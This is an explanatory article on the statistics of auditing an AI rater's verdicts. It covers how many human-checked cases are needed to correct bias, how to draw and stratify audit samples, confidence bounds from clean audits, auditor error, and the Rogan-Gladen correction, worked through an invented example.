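# How many audited cases an overseer needs before trusting a learned model of an AI system's errors

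## What an error model is for and what it has to beat

An error model is a statistical model of when, or how often, an AI system is wrong. The overseer, the person or team responsible for checking the system's outputs, builds one from audited cases, which are outputs that a human has found to be right or wrong. The overseer looks for a pattern in the mistakes and applies it to the far larger number of outputs that nobody has checked. Epidemiologists have long done much the same with unreliable diagnostic tests, and economists with forecasts that are consistently too high or too low.

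Checking takes time and money, so the audited sample is usually small, and a pattern in a small sample may be mostly chance. An overseer who acts on such a pattern can end up with less accurate judgments than one who never audited any cases. The number of audited cases needed before acting on the model is better than ignoring it depends on what the overseer wants the model for and what would have happened without it.

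In this invented example, an AI rater judges 20,000 answers a month. The calculations about it below are original and don't come from a published source. The rater states the probability that each verdict is right, and these stated confidences average 95%. Its actual accuracy is 90%, so about 2,000 verdicts a month are wrong, twice as many as the stated confidence implies. The overseer can see the stated confidence but not the accuracy, and can check only dozens or hundreds of verdicts to estimate it.

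A five-point gap would be modest for a real system. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer hard multiple-choice questions with images from the MMMU-Pro benchmark and state their confidence. All eight were overconfident on average, Claude Sonnet 5 by 10.1 points and the worst by 59.6. An overseer also can't guess a model's calibration (the agreement between stated confidence and the share of outputs that are right) from its general ability. Among the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

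### Three uses, and what doing nothing means for each

The overseer may want to correct an overall figure, such as the rater's accuracy this month. The same problem arises when someone reports the share of answers that an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's outputs, marked correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the extreme case of a judge that marks everything correct, which produces a score of 100% however many answers are right. The paper's remedy is to estimate from human-labelled cases how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones, then use those two rates to correct the raw score.

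Doing nothing can mean reporting the raw figure, 95%, or it can mean ignoring the rater's confidence and reporting the audit average, the share of audited verdicts that turned out right. People often forget the audit average, and it is the harder of the two to beat. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) treats an unbiased estimate of this kind, used alone, as the natural conservative alternative. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the audit average with prediction-powered inference, which takes the AI's average over all the outputs and adjusts it by the AI's average error on the audited ones. PPI++ is an adaptive version of that method, and its inventors had written that it would "always improve" on human labels alone. Mani and colleagues proved that PPI++ does worse than the audit average when there are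 few audited cases and the AI labels only weakly track the truth.

Choi and colleagues found a similarly discouraging result for LLM judges. They had each of eight models judge the other seven on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, giving 56 pairings. Correcting the judge's score took fewer human labels than a plain random audit of the same precision in only 6 pairings, even under idealised assumptions that favour the judge.

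A second use is to correct individual outputs or scores. The overseer might lower each stated confidence, or overturn verdicts that the error model marks as doubtful. *AURA* (2026), for example, uses human-verified examples to improve an LLM judge's verdicts one by one. In two of its tests, it did better than rival methods while using about 101 and 279 verified examples, compared with 590 and 1,777 for the rivals. Doing nothing here means leaving each score or verdict as the AI gave it.

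The overseer can also use the error model for routing, which means deciding which outputs to accept and which to send to another reviewer. Without an error model, the overseer can accept everything, which lets all 2,000 wrong verdicts through, or review everything, which takes 20,000 reviews to find those 2,000. The error model should beat both, but a stricter test is to compare it with sending the same number of outputs to review at random. This separates the value of knowing where the errors are from the value of getting more second opinions. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, included this control when they tested chains of cheap models in which each model passes its least confident items to the next. On three of five kinds of hallucination, the chain improved on the best single model by 1.9 to 3.3 points of balanced accuracy (the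 average of the success rates on faulty and on sound answers).

An audit that is large enough for one of these purposes can be useless for another. For example, an overseer who learns that the rater is five points overconfident can correct the monthly figure, but still won't know which 2,000 verdicts are wrong.

### Bias, variance and the break-even number

An estimate's error comes from bias and variance, and reducing one can increase the other. Bias is the average error. The raw 95%, for example, is five points too high this month and will be five points too high next month if nothing changes. Variance measures how much an estimate varies from one audit sample to another, and its square root, the standard error, is the typical size of that variation. For an average over n randomly chosen cases, the standard error is s/√n, where s² is the variance of a single case, so halving it takes four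 times as many cases.

The rater's verdicts are right 90% of the time, which gives a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and an s of 0.3. An audit of 100 cases therefore has a standard error of 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors, or roughly 6 points, either side of the estimate. If many overseers each drew a sample and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. The formula was also roughly right when Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5, which answered 80.54% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Using 200 human labels gave a typical error of 2.46 points when high- and low-confidence cases were sampled in proportion to their numbers.

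Statisticians usually combine the two errors using the average squared error of an estimate, because it equals the squared bias plus the variance. Removing bias can therefore increase the total if it adds enough variance. Adding bias can also reduce the total. Rajnarayan and Wolpert (2008) point out in *Bias-Variance Trade-offs* that a little deliberate bias often greatly reduces variance in small samples.

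The break-even number is the count of audited cases at which using the error model is, on average, no better and no worse than doing nothing. To derive it, we subtract each audited verdict's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) from its stated confidence. The average of these differences is the estimated bias. For simplicity, we assume that the rater always states 95%, so the difference is −0.05 for a right verdict and 0.95 for a wrong one. With nine in ten verdicts right, the true bias b is 0.05, and the variance of the differences is again 0.09.

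An overseer who leaves the raw figure alone is off by b, a squared error of b². An overseer who subtracts the estimated bias gets rid of b but takes on the error of the estimate, which has an average square of s²/n. So the correction helps on average only if

s²/n < b², or in other words n > s²/b².

For the rater that is 0.09/0.0025 = 36 audited cases. On average, the correction is better than the raw figure above that number and worse below it.

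The same rule covers the simplest correction of individual scores, which is to subtract the estimated bias from every stated confidence. This lowers the average squared gap between confidence and outcome by b² and raises it by the squared error of the estimate, so the break-even number is again 36. Subtler ways of recalibrating scores have more to estimate. Subtracting five points from every score doesn't change routing, because the scores stay in the same order. An overseer who reviews the 1,000 least confident verdicts will review the same 1,000 as before.

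If the rater's stated confidence is always 95%, subtracting the estimated bias from it just gives the audited accuracy. So 36 audited cases are enough only to justify preferring the audit average to the rater's own confidence. A more elaborate error model has to improve on that average, and it can do so only where stated confidence differs between right and wrong verdicts.

Because b² is in the denominator, the smaller the AI's bias, the more audited cases it takes to improve on its answers. With the same variance, breaking even would take 9 cases at a bias of 10 points, 225 at 2 points and 900 at 1 point.

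The same crossover occurs in other fields. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) used figures from a blood pressure study and found that in small samples, the crude method's bias increased error less than the large variance of a standard correction. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that epidemiologists showed in 2003 that the correction for imperfect diagnostic tests, now used for LLM judges, can have a higher mean squared error than the raw figure. In *Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration* (2026), which estimates the properties of test questions from a pilot sample, the uncorrected estimate had the lower mean squared error until the pilot reached a size of about 100 to 250.

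That last paper still does not recommend the uncorrected estimate for small pilots, with good reason, because noise averages out over many uses and bias does not. Suppose the overseer audits only 20 verdicts a month. Each month's corrected figure has a larger squared error on average than the raw one (0.0045 against 0.0025). Over a year, though, the average of twelve corrected figures has a squared error of about 0.0004, while the average of twelve raw figures is still five points too high. The break-even number of audited cases applies to whichever figure the overseer cares about, so an overseer who cares about the yearly figure should count all the cases audited that year.

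All of this assumes that the audited cases resemble the ones being corrected. Fiedler simulated a comparison of two models whose true accuracies differed by five points, and corrected both scores with one shared set of judge error rates. When the judge was much better at grading one model than the other, the corrected comparison had a larger bias and less reliable intervals than the uncorrected one. In a test on real biology questions, the correction produced a confident result in favor of the wrong model. Auditing more cases doesn't fix this, because it only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

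### Three standards of trust

"Better on average" is a weak promise. At exactly 36 cases the standard error is five points, the same size as the bias. The correction does harm, in the sense of leaving the figure further from the truth than before, whenever the estimate misses by more than one standard error, and under the normal curve that happens 32% of the time, or about one time in three. (An exact count for a rater that always states 95% comes out nearer one in four, because 36 verdicts can only contain a whole number of errors. The normal curve is good enough for planning.)

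A correction can improve a figure more often than not and still increase its average squared error. With 17 audited cases, the corrected figure is closer to the truth than the raw figure slightly more than half the time, but its average squared error is still about twice as high because the misses are large.

An overseer might therefore also require that the correction be unlikely to do harm. For a 5% chance of harm, the bias has to be 1.96 standard errors, which requires 1.96², or about 3.84, times as many cases as breaking even. For the rater, that is 139 cases. This seems the natural standard when a bad correction would go straight into use without further review.

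Convincing a sceptical outsider that the correction is better takes even more cases. The convention is to require an 80% chance of detecting the bias with a test at the 5% level, which would raise a false alarm one time in twenty if there were no bias. That multiplies the break-even number by (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85, and gives 283 cases.

The multipliers stay the same whatever the bias. The numbers below keep the variance at 0.09.

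| True bias | Better on average | Unlikely to do harm (5% chance) | Shown to be better (80% chance of detection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | more than 9 | 35 | 71 |
| 5 points | more than 36 | 139 | 283 |
| 2 points | more than 225 | 865 | 1,766 |

The 9 in the top row is unreliable. The normal approximation is poor at such small sample sizes, and a single lucky sample can make the correction badly wrong. With 15 audited verdicts, a rater that is wrong 10% of the time has a 21% chance of showing no errors, in which case the correction raises the reported accuracy from 95% to 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a software package for this kind of analysis that reports no statistics from fewer than 15 human labels. That cutoff is based loosely on simulations and seems sensible as a minimum, though low.

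A correction can be worth making before a significance test has found a bias. Wallace (1972), in *Weaker Criteria and Tests for Linear Restrictions in Regression*, observed that the standard test does not capture the trade-off between bias and variance. Goodwin and Lawton (2003), in *Debiasing forecasts*, studied human forecasts and concluded that always correcting is preferable to waiting for the test, even when the test's assumptions hold.

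With 36 audited cases, a significance test has only about a 17% chance of detecting the rater's five-point bias. It detects the bias only when the estimate is at least 9.8 points, nearly twice the true value. If the overseer subtracts that estimate, the figure goes from five points too high to at least 4.8 points too low. Waiting for significance at this sample size therefore leads either to no correction or to an overcorrection that barely reduces the error at best.

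However, "always correct" is wrong when too few cases have been audited. With 10 audited cases, the corrected figure for the rater has more than three times the average squared error of the raw one. The advice also depends on the bias staying the same. Croushore (2026), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, tried to remove the bias from American professional forecasters' predictions of inflation, using only what was known at each date. Even where past data showed a clear bias, correcting it often failed to improve later forecasts. In some cases the error fell by 5% or more, but never by a statistically significant amount. Forecast bias can appear and disappear as the economy changes, and an AI rater's bias can do the same when its developer updates it or the mix of answers changes. The break-even number is therefore best treated as a minimum for a stable system, and the higher standards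 give some protection against having misjudged b.

An overseer who falls short of the chosen standard can still report the estimated bias. According to *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias*, the rule in measurement science is to correct for bias and include the correction's own uncertainty in the result, or, where correcting is impractical, to state the bias beside the uncorrected figure. With 30 audited verdicts, four of them wrong, the overseer would leave the 95% figure in place and add that the audit suggests it is about 8 points too high, give or take 12.

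## Drawing the audit sample

A break-even number of 36 holds only if the 36 audited verdicts resemble the other 19,964. The overseer can't check this directly without knowing which of the others are wrong, but can instead pick the cases at random, using a rule that gives every verdict a known, nonzero probability of selection. The simplest way is to number the month's verdicts and have a computer draw 100 of the numbers.

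Drawing the audit sample at random greatly narrows the estimate of the rater's accuracy. Suppose 90 of 100 audited verdicts are right. Without any assumption about how those 100 were chosen, we know only that 90 verdicts are right and 10 are wrong, and the other 19,900 could each be right or wrong. By a formula that Choi and colleagues give for this situation, the rater's accuracy could then be anywhere between 0.45% and 99.95%. A random draw narrows that to 90%, give or take about 6 points.

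### What goes wrong when someone picks the cases

Many overseers prefer to audit the cases where they expect errors, such as the verdicts with the lowest confidence. To see the effect of this choice, suppose the rater's confidence varies as follows, with the same overall averages as before.

| Group | Verdicts | Average stated confidence | Actually right | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 4,000 | 83% | 70% | 1,200 |
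| High confidence | 16,000 | 98% | 95% | 800 |
| All | 20,000 | 95% | 90% | 2,000 |

An overseer who audits only the low-confidence group will find that the rater is 13 points overconfident. Subtracting 13 points from the overall 95% gives 82%, which is further from the true 90% than the uncorrected figure. Auditing more low-confidence verdicts won't fix this, and it can't turn up any of the 800 confident mistakes.

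Drawing the audit sample from complaints distorts it in a different way. People complain when the rater fails their correct answers, but seldom when it passes their wrong ones. The sample could therefore make the rater look too strict even if most of its mistakes come from being too lenient.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, the definitive test, only to men whose PSA is above some threshold, so they learn little about cancer in men below it. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, when only patients with a positive result get the definitive test, studies overestimate how well the screening test catches disease and underestimate how well it clears healthy people. *Bayesian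 Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review of 145 studies in which 26% had verification bias that their authors had not recognised, and another in which 54% of 112 studies had it.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a standard correction, due to Begg and Greenes, that uses the disease rates among verified patients to estimate how many unverified patients are ill. An overseer could likewise apply each confidence group's audited error rate to the rest of that group. But the correction needs enough audited cases in every group. The simulation study on PSA-style data found it inadequate when the test had missed few cases of disease, and the rater's confident mistakes pose the same difficulty. If the overseer has audited only 20 high-confidence verdicts, there is a 36% chance that all 20 are right, and the correction would then put the number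 of confident mistakes at zero instead of 800.

An overseer can still audit suspicious cases more heavily if each case's chance of selection is known and the analysis accounts for it. The method, called inverse-probability weighting, counts a case that had a 1-in-40 chance of selection as 40 cases. Suppose the overseer draws 100 verdicts at random from the 4,000 in the low-confidence group and 100 from the 16,000 in the high-confidence group, and finds 30 errors in the first sample and 5 in the second. Each low-confidence case counts as 40 verdicts and each high-confidence case as 160, so the estimated number of errors is 30 × 40 + 5 × 160 = 2,000, which is correct. Without the weights, the overseer would estimate an error rate of 17.5% (35 errors in 200 cases) instead of 10%.

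Financial auditors worked out most of the practical rules long ago. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard for audits of American public companies, requires that every item have a chance of selection and recommends drawing from the whole period under audit. For the rater, that means drawing from the entire month rather than the first convenient batch. The standard also allows haphazard selection, which it distinguishes from random selection, but an overseer should avoid it because the formulas below require known selection probabilities.

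The overseer also has to decide in advance what counts as an error and how to treat cases the human auditor can't settle. Under the US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which federal auditors use, an auditor who can't test a selected item should count it as a failure. Dropping unsettled cases tends to understate the AI's error rate, since it probably errs most on the hard ones. If a sample of 100 cases has 10 clear errors and 5 unsettled cases, its error rate is between 10% and 15%.

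### How much a clean audit proves

The best-known calculation in audit sampling concerns an audit that finds no errors at all. If a share p of the verdicts is wrong, the chance that n randomly drawn verdicts are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The overseer wants n large enough that a clean audit would be unlikely if the error rate were really p or more. At 95% confidence, "unlikely" means a chance of at most 5%:

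(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or in other words n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 5% this gives 58.4, so 59 clean cases support the claim that fewer than 5% of verdicts are wrong. Solving the formula for p gives the upper limit on the error rate after n clean cases at confidence c, which is 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n). *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses this version and lists the clean trials needed at 95% confidence: 29 for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

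By the rule of three, the upper limit after n clean cases is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is very nearly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This gives 60 cases for a limit of 5% and 300 for 1%, which is accurate enough in practice.

Current audit guidance agrees with the formula to within about one case. The tables of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), reproduced in Derks (2024), give 59 cases for a 5% limit and 149 for a 2% limit. The PCAOB's example uses 60. GAO gives 58, at which the chance of a clean audit is 5.1%. GAO also allows 45 cases for tests of an organisation's internal controls, at 90% confidence, reasoning that auditors usually get further evidence from other tests. An overseer who has only the audit sample lacks that further evidence.

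An audit that allows no errors needs few cases but is hard to pass. The rater, which is wrong 10% of the time, should fail, and it has only about one chance in 500 of getting through 59 cases without an error. But a far better rater, wrong only 1% of the time, would still fail 45% of the time. An overseer who expects some errors should therefore plan a larger audit that permits a few. The number of cases needed grows as the expected error rate approaches the limit. In the AICPA tables, showing an error rate below 5% takes 93 cases if the expected rate is 1%, 181 if it is 2%, 361 if it is 3% and 1,348 if it is 4%.

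These tables depend on three assumptions. The first is that the sample is selected randomly. The second is that the population is much larger than the sample. GAO's tables are for populations of more than 5,000 items, which the rater's 20,000 verdicts easily exceed, though according to the manual, population size makes little difference unless the sample is more than 10% of the population. The third assumption, which people break most often, is that the auditor fixed the sample size beforehand.

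Suppose an overseer audits 59 verdicts, finds one error, and extends the sample to 93 because the table permits one error at that size. If the AI fails again, the overseer extends the sample to 124, where the table permits two. This gives the AI several attempts at the test. An AI that is wrong exactly 5% of the time would pass the first test 4.8% of the time, but its chance of passing rises to 7.5% with one extension and 9.3% with two. GAO tells auditors not to evaluate enlarged samples with its standard tables and says that unplanned expansion is generally not appropriate. An overseer who wants the option of extending the sample should write it into the plan and use limits designed for repeated testing.

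Most audits of AI systems do find errors, and then the overseer needs an interval. The simple formula from the previous section, two standard errors either side, behaves poorly when errors are few. A better one, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, collects every error rate under which the observed result would lie within z standard errors of what was expected. With p̂ as the observed rate, its ends are

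(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 10 errors in 100 cases, this gives about 5.5% to 17.4%. The rater could therefore be making anywhere from 1,100 to almost 3,500 mistakes a month. An overseer who cares only about the upper limit can place the whole 5% risk on that side, which lowers it slightly. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, taken from the AICPA guide, gives 16.4%.

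### Why rare errors need far larger audits

An audit of 100 of the rater's verdicts yields about 90 right ones and 10 wrong ones. The wrong ones are much more useful for learning what distinguishes errors, since the overseer will have plenty of right verdicts in any case. The number of errors found also determines how precisely the overseer can estimate the error rate. For an error rate p estimated from n audited cases, the standard error as a fraction of the rate is √((1 − p)/np). Since np is the expected number of errors, this is roughly one over the square root of the number found. With 10 errors, the standard error is about 30% of the rate. Reducing it to 10% takes about 90 errors, which for the rater means auditing 900 cases.

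An error model usually has several features, such as the topic, the length of the answer and the rater's confidence, and each one needs its own evidence. A rule of thumb from medical statistics is to have ten cases of the rarer outcome for every feature. Statisticians dispute that figure, but it's a fair first guess. A model with five features would then need 50 errors.

The zero-error formula also gives the number of cases to audit for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error that occurs at a given rate. This is the same as the number of clean cases that would rule out that rate.

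| Error rate | Cases for a 95% chance of one error | Cases for ten errors on average | Cases for fifty errors on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 100 | 500 |
| 5% | 59 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

The same arithmetic applies to any particular kind of error. If 1% of the rater's verdicts accept invented citations, an audit of 100 will contain one such verdict on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. An error model fitted to that audit can't correct this kind of error, however well it performs on average. In the last row, finding fifty errors takes more cases than the rater produces in two months.

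A random sample can also be used to estimate how often kinds of error that nobody has seen yet occur. A classic estimate, developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, divides the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once by the number of cases. If an audit of 200 verdicts finds four kinds of error with a single example each, then about 4/200, or 2%, of all verdicts probably contain kinds of error that the audit missed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper limits for this quantity that stay valid while testing continues. It tests them by drawing 3,000 sessions at a time from 4,961 coding sessions whose failures had already been sorted into kinds, so the true answer was known. The estimate requires random draws, so it can't be made from the one-off errors in a pile of complaints.

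### Dividing the sample between groups

In a simple random sample, the number of low-confidence verdicts varies by luck, and that adds noise to the result. Stratified sampling removes this noise by splitting the population into groups, or strata, and drawing a fixed number at random from each. If group j contains a share π_j of all verdicts, and its audited verdicts are right at the rate θ̂_j, the estimated overall accuracy is the weighted sum Σ π_j θ̂_j. Its variance is approximately

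Σ π_j² S_j² / n_j,

where n_j is the number of cases audited in the group and S_j² is the variance within it, θ_j(1 − θ_j). Stated confidence works well for forming the groups even when it is badly calibrated. As Choi and colleagues point out, it only has to separate verdicts with different accuracies, because the audited cases supply the accuracies themselves.

The overseer then divides a budget of n cases between K groups. Equal allocation gives each group n/K. Proportional allocation gives each group nπ_j, so the sample has the same composition as the population. Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, makes n_j proportional to π_j S_j and has the lowest variance of any division. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows why by adding one case at a time. An extra case in group j lowers the variance by π_j² S_j² / (n_j(n_j + 1)), so the best plan is always to put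 the next case where this reduction is largest. This favours large or unpredictable groups, but the reduction shrinks as a group receives more cases. If cases in some groups take longer to check, the allocation becomes proportional to π_j S_j / √c_j, where c_j is the time needed to check one case. A group that takes four times as long per case gets half as many cases as it otherwise would.

For the rater's two confidence groups and 200 audited cases, the options compare as follows.

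| Allocation | Low-confidence cases | High-confidence cases | Standard error | Errors found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 40 | about 160 | 2.12 points | 20 |
| Proportional | 40 | 160 | 2.00 points | 20 |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 1.97 points | 35 |
| Neyman | 69 | 131 | 1.88 points | 27 |

The standard errors differ little between designs, but the equal split turns up 35 errors, 75% more than a simple random sample of the same size. This gives an overseer who mainly wants to fit an error model a good reason to choose the equal split here. The weights keep the overall estimate unbiased. However, only 5 of the 35 errors come from the high-confidence group, so the overseer will learn mostly about errors outside that group.

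Equal allocation did well in this example because there are only two groups and neither is tiny. With more groups, it can be very wasteful. Choi and colleagues compared the three stratified allocations in simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions. They sorted the answers into five bands of stated confidence, merged any band with fewer than 25 answers into its neighbour, and simulated 5,000 audits for each allocation at each of five budgets. None of the allocations produced noticeable bias, but with 200 labels the root-mean-square error (the typical size of a miss) was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under ideal Neyman allocation.

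Most of GPT-5.5's answers fell into one or two bands, so equal allocation put much of the sample in bands that barely affect the total. Since error falls with the square root of the sample size, a proportional audit could have matched the equal one's 4.56 points with only about 58 labels. A simple random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so proportional stratification reduced error about as much as 50 extra labels would have, and the only additional work was sorting the answers first. The ideal allocation reduced error almost no further, and it can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the true accuracy of every band.

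Proportional allocation also maximizes the strength of a guarantee that Choi and colleagues derive from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance of a large miss whatever the accuracies of the groups. But the guarantee requires 738 audited cases to be 95% sure of landing within 5 points, compared with about 139 for the rater under the normal approximation. In Choi and colleagues' simulations, large misses were always rarer than the guarantee allowed.

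Results on other data also favour the simple method. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, replayed human evaluations from three datasets of preferences between AI responses and from 19 question-answering systems. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within groups of similar automatic scores. Unequal allocation reduced the error further in some datasets but increased it in others. The error increased because the scores indicated high confidence on items where human judgments varied, so the allocation gave those items too few labels. The 800 confident mistakes pose the same risk, because an overseer who trusts the rater's 98% when dividing the sample will audit most heavily where the rater reports less confidence.

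Unequal allocation helps more when the AI's reliability differs sharply between groups. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) found that one condition for large savings was that the LLM judge predicted human ratings well on some dimensions and poorly on others. An overseer can use such differences if earlier audits have revealed them, but one who only suspects them has to check first.

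### Pilot audits and methods that choose the cases

Overseers usually estimate the variances with a pilot, auditing a few cases in every group, and then divide the remaining audits by Neyman's rule. But small pilots estimate variances badly. Ten cases from the rater's high-confidence group have a 60% chance of containing no errors. If they contain none, the estimated variance is zero, and applying the rule literally would assign no more audits to a group with 800 mistakes in it.

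Choi and colleagues prevent this by adding half a success and half a failure to each group's pilot of ten. Ten right verdicts out of ten then count as 10.5 out of 11, or 95.5%, which happens to be close to the true 95%. In the final calculation, they take the number of right outputs in each group's pilot as known, and use only the second-stage sample to estimate how many of the group's remaining outputs are right.

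Pooling the two stages would bias the estimated error rate, because the pilot's results affect how many cases follow. A group whose pilot has few errors by luck gets few further cases, so the pilot dominates its average, while a group with an unlucky pilot gets more cases, which dilute the pilot's result. For a mostly accurate group, the pooled average therefore slightly understates the AI's error rate.

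Even careful pilots have had mixed results. *TS-Neyman* found that rules which treat the pilot's variance estimates as exact can have more than ten times the error of better methods when the pilot is sparse. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than a balanced split. Morikawa and colleagues propose drawing a variance for each group at random from the range that the data so far allow, then using those draws to choose which group to audit next. Groups with few audited cases have a wide range of plausible variances, so they continue to receive some audits. On a real dataset of online comments, this method reduced the mean squared error by roughly 7% to 14% compared with equal allocation.

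Liu and colleagues also tried pilots, pulling the resulting allocation part of the way back towards one based on scores alone. This helped for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight comparisons on the preference data. When pilot and later labels were pooled, the nominal 95% intervals for the question-answering systems contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. For the rater, even perfect knowledge of the variances would only reduce the standard error from 2.00 to 1.88 points, so there is little to gain from a pilot. I expect most overseers to do better with proportional allocation and no pilot, at least until they have a few months of audits to draw on.

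Other methods pick individual cases. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) avoids a paid pilot by using the variation in a substitute model's answers to guess where the target model's results will vary. Active inference focuses labelling on items where the AI's predictions are uncertain. Liu and colleagues adapted a robust version of it and found that it beat its own random-sampling control for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat the proportional stratified average for only four.

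The kind of uncertainty used to choose cases also matters. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates a judge's ignorance, which expert labels can reduce, from real disagreement among experts, which they can't. Ranking cases by total uncertainty mixes the two and uses labels on cases that will stay controversial. Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, by sending the top-ranked tenth for more labels. Ranking by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, and ranking by total uncertainty removed 8.2. But simply choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far removed 14.3, which is not meaningfully different from ranking by ignorance.

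The judge's stated confidence was useless for this purpose. In a companion experiment, the judge had to predict the rolls of biased dice from written descriptions. Its stated confidence averaged 90.9 out of 100 when the description contained no information, but 14.8 when the description was almost completely informative and the judge's predictions were nearly perfect.

Sending the top tenth of a ranking to experts can improve the labels of those cases, but it provides no reliable information about the other nine tenths, because they had no chance of selection. An overseer who uses such a ranking should keep a separate random sample to measure error rates.

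### When the human auditors are wrong

The calculations so far assume that the human's label is correct. But the PCAOB's standard warns that an auditor may fail to recognise a misstatement in a document, which would make the procedure ineffective even if the auditor examined every item.

Choi and colleagues set out the arithmetic. Let s be the share of right verdicts that the human auditor marks as right, and a the share of wrong verdicts that the auditor also marks as right. If the AI's true accuracy is θ, the audit will on average report

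r = sθ + a(1 − θ).

Suppose the rater's auditors catch every wrong verdict but also mistakenly reject one in 18 right ones. The audit then gives an accuracy of 85% when the true figure is 90%. The overseer concludes that the rater is 10 points overconfident and lowers its stated confidence from 95% to 85%, which is 5 points too low instead of 5 points too high. Auditing more cases will not make this correction more accurate than leaving the confidence at 95%.

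Auditors' mistakes in both directions can cancel out in the total and still spoil the error model. Suppose the auditors reject 3% of right verdicts and miss 20% of wrong ones, perhaps because they see the rater's confident verdict before forming their own view. The audit reports 89.3% accuracy, so close to the true 90% that nobody would suspect a problem. Yet 27 of every 107 verdicts marked as errors are actually right, so an error model fitted to these labels learns from examples of error that are about one-quarter false, while a fifth of the real errors are labelled as successes. The same labels may later be used to set a threshold or measure an LLM judge's reliability, and their mistakes will affect those results too.

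If s and a are known, the overseer can recover the true accuracy as θ = (r − a)/(s − a), though in this example it takes about 1.8 times as many audited cases to reach the same precision as with perfect auditors. The overseer usually has to estimate s and a by having a more careful panel recheck some of the cases. If the panel rechecks 200 randomly chosen verdicts, only about 20 will be wrong, and the estimate of a depends on those 20. Uncertainty about s and a then leaves a standard error of about 1.9 points in the corrected accuracy, however many more verdicts the ordinary auditors read. Once this error dominates, the overseer should use further human time to recheck old cases rather than draw new ones.

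## Correcting an overall accuracy figure

Suppose the overseer wants to know what share of the month's 20,000 answers is correct. The rater has passed 82% of them, but it has passed some wrong answers and failed some correct ones. Human auditors can check perhaps 200 answers. The overseer wants one estimate that uses both the auditors' few reliable labels and the rater's many unreliable ones.

In this continuation of the example, 80% of the answers are actually correct. The rater passes 95% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It therefore wrongly fails 800 answers and wrongly passes 1,200, which gives the same 2,000 mistakes as before. The two kinds of mistake partly cancel out, so the raw pass rate is only two points too high.

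### The Rogan–Gladen formula

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The algebra is the same as for the human auditors' mistakes in the previous section, with the rater in the auditors' place. If the rater passes a share q of all the answers, a share s of the correct ones (its sensitivity) and a share a of the wrong ones (its false-positive rate), the share of correct answers is

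θ = (q − a)/(s − a).

The overseer knows q, because the rater has judged every answer, and uses the audit to estimate s and a. Suppose the auditors check 200 randomly drawn answers and find 156 correct and 44 wrong. If the rater had passed 148 of the correct ones and 13 of the wrong ones, then s is about 94.9% and a is about 29.5%, and the corrected figure is (0.820 − 0.295)/(0.949 − 0.295), or 80.3%.

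That is very close to the truth, but partly by luck. With n₁ correct and n₀ wrong answers in the audit, the variance of the corrected figure is approximately

[θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²a(1 − a)/n₀] / (s − a)².

The variance of the corrected figure is the uncertainty about how often the rater passes correct answers and how often it passes wrong ones, divided by the square of the difference between those two rates, which Choi and colleagues call the discrimination gap. Dividing by the square of this rater's gap, 0.65, more than doubles the variance, and a gap of 0.3 would multiply it by 11. With 200 audited answers, the rater's corrected figure has a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with 2.8 for the audit average, which ignores the rater and reports only that 156 of the 200 answers were correct.

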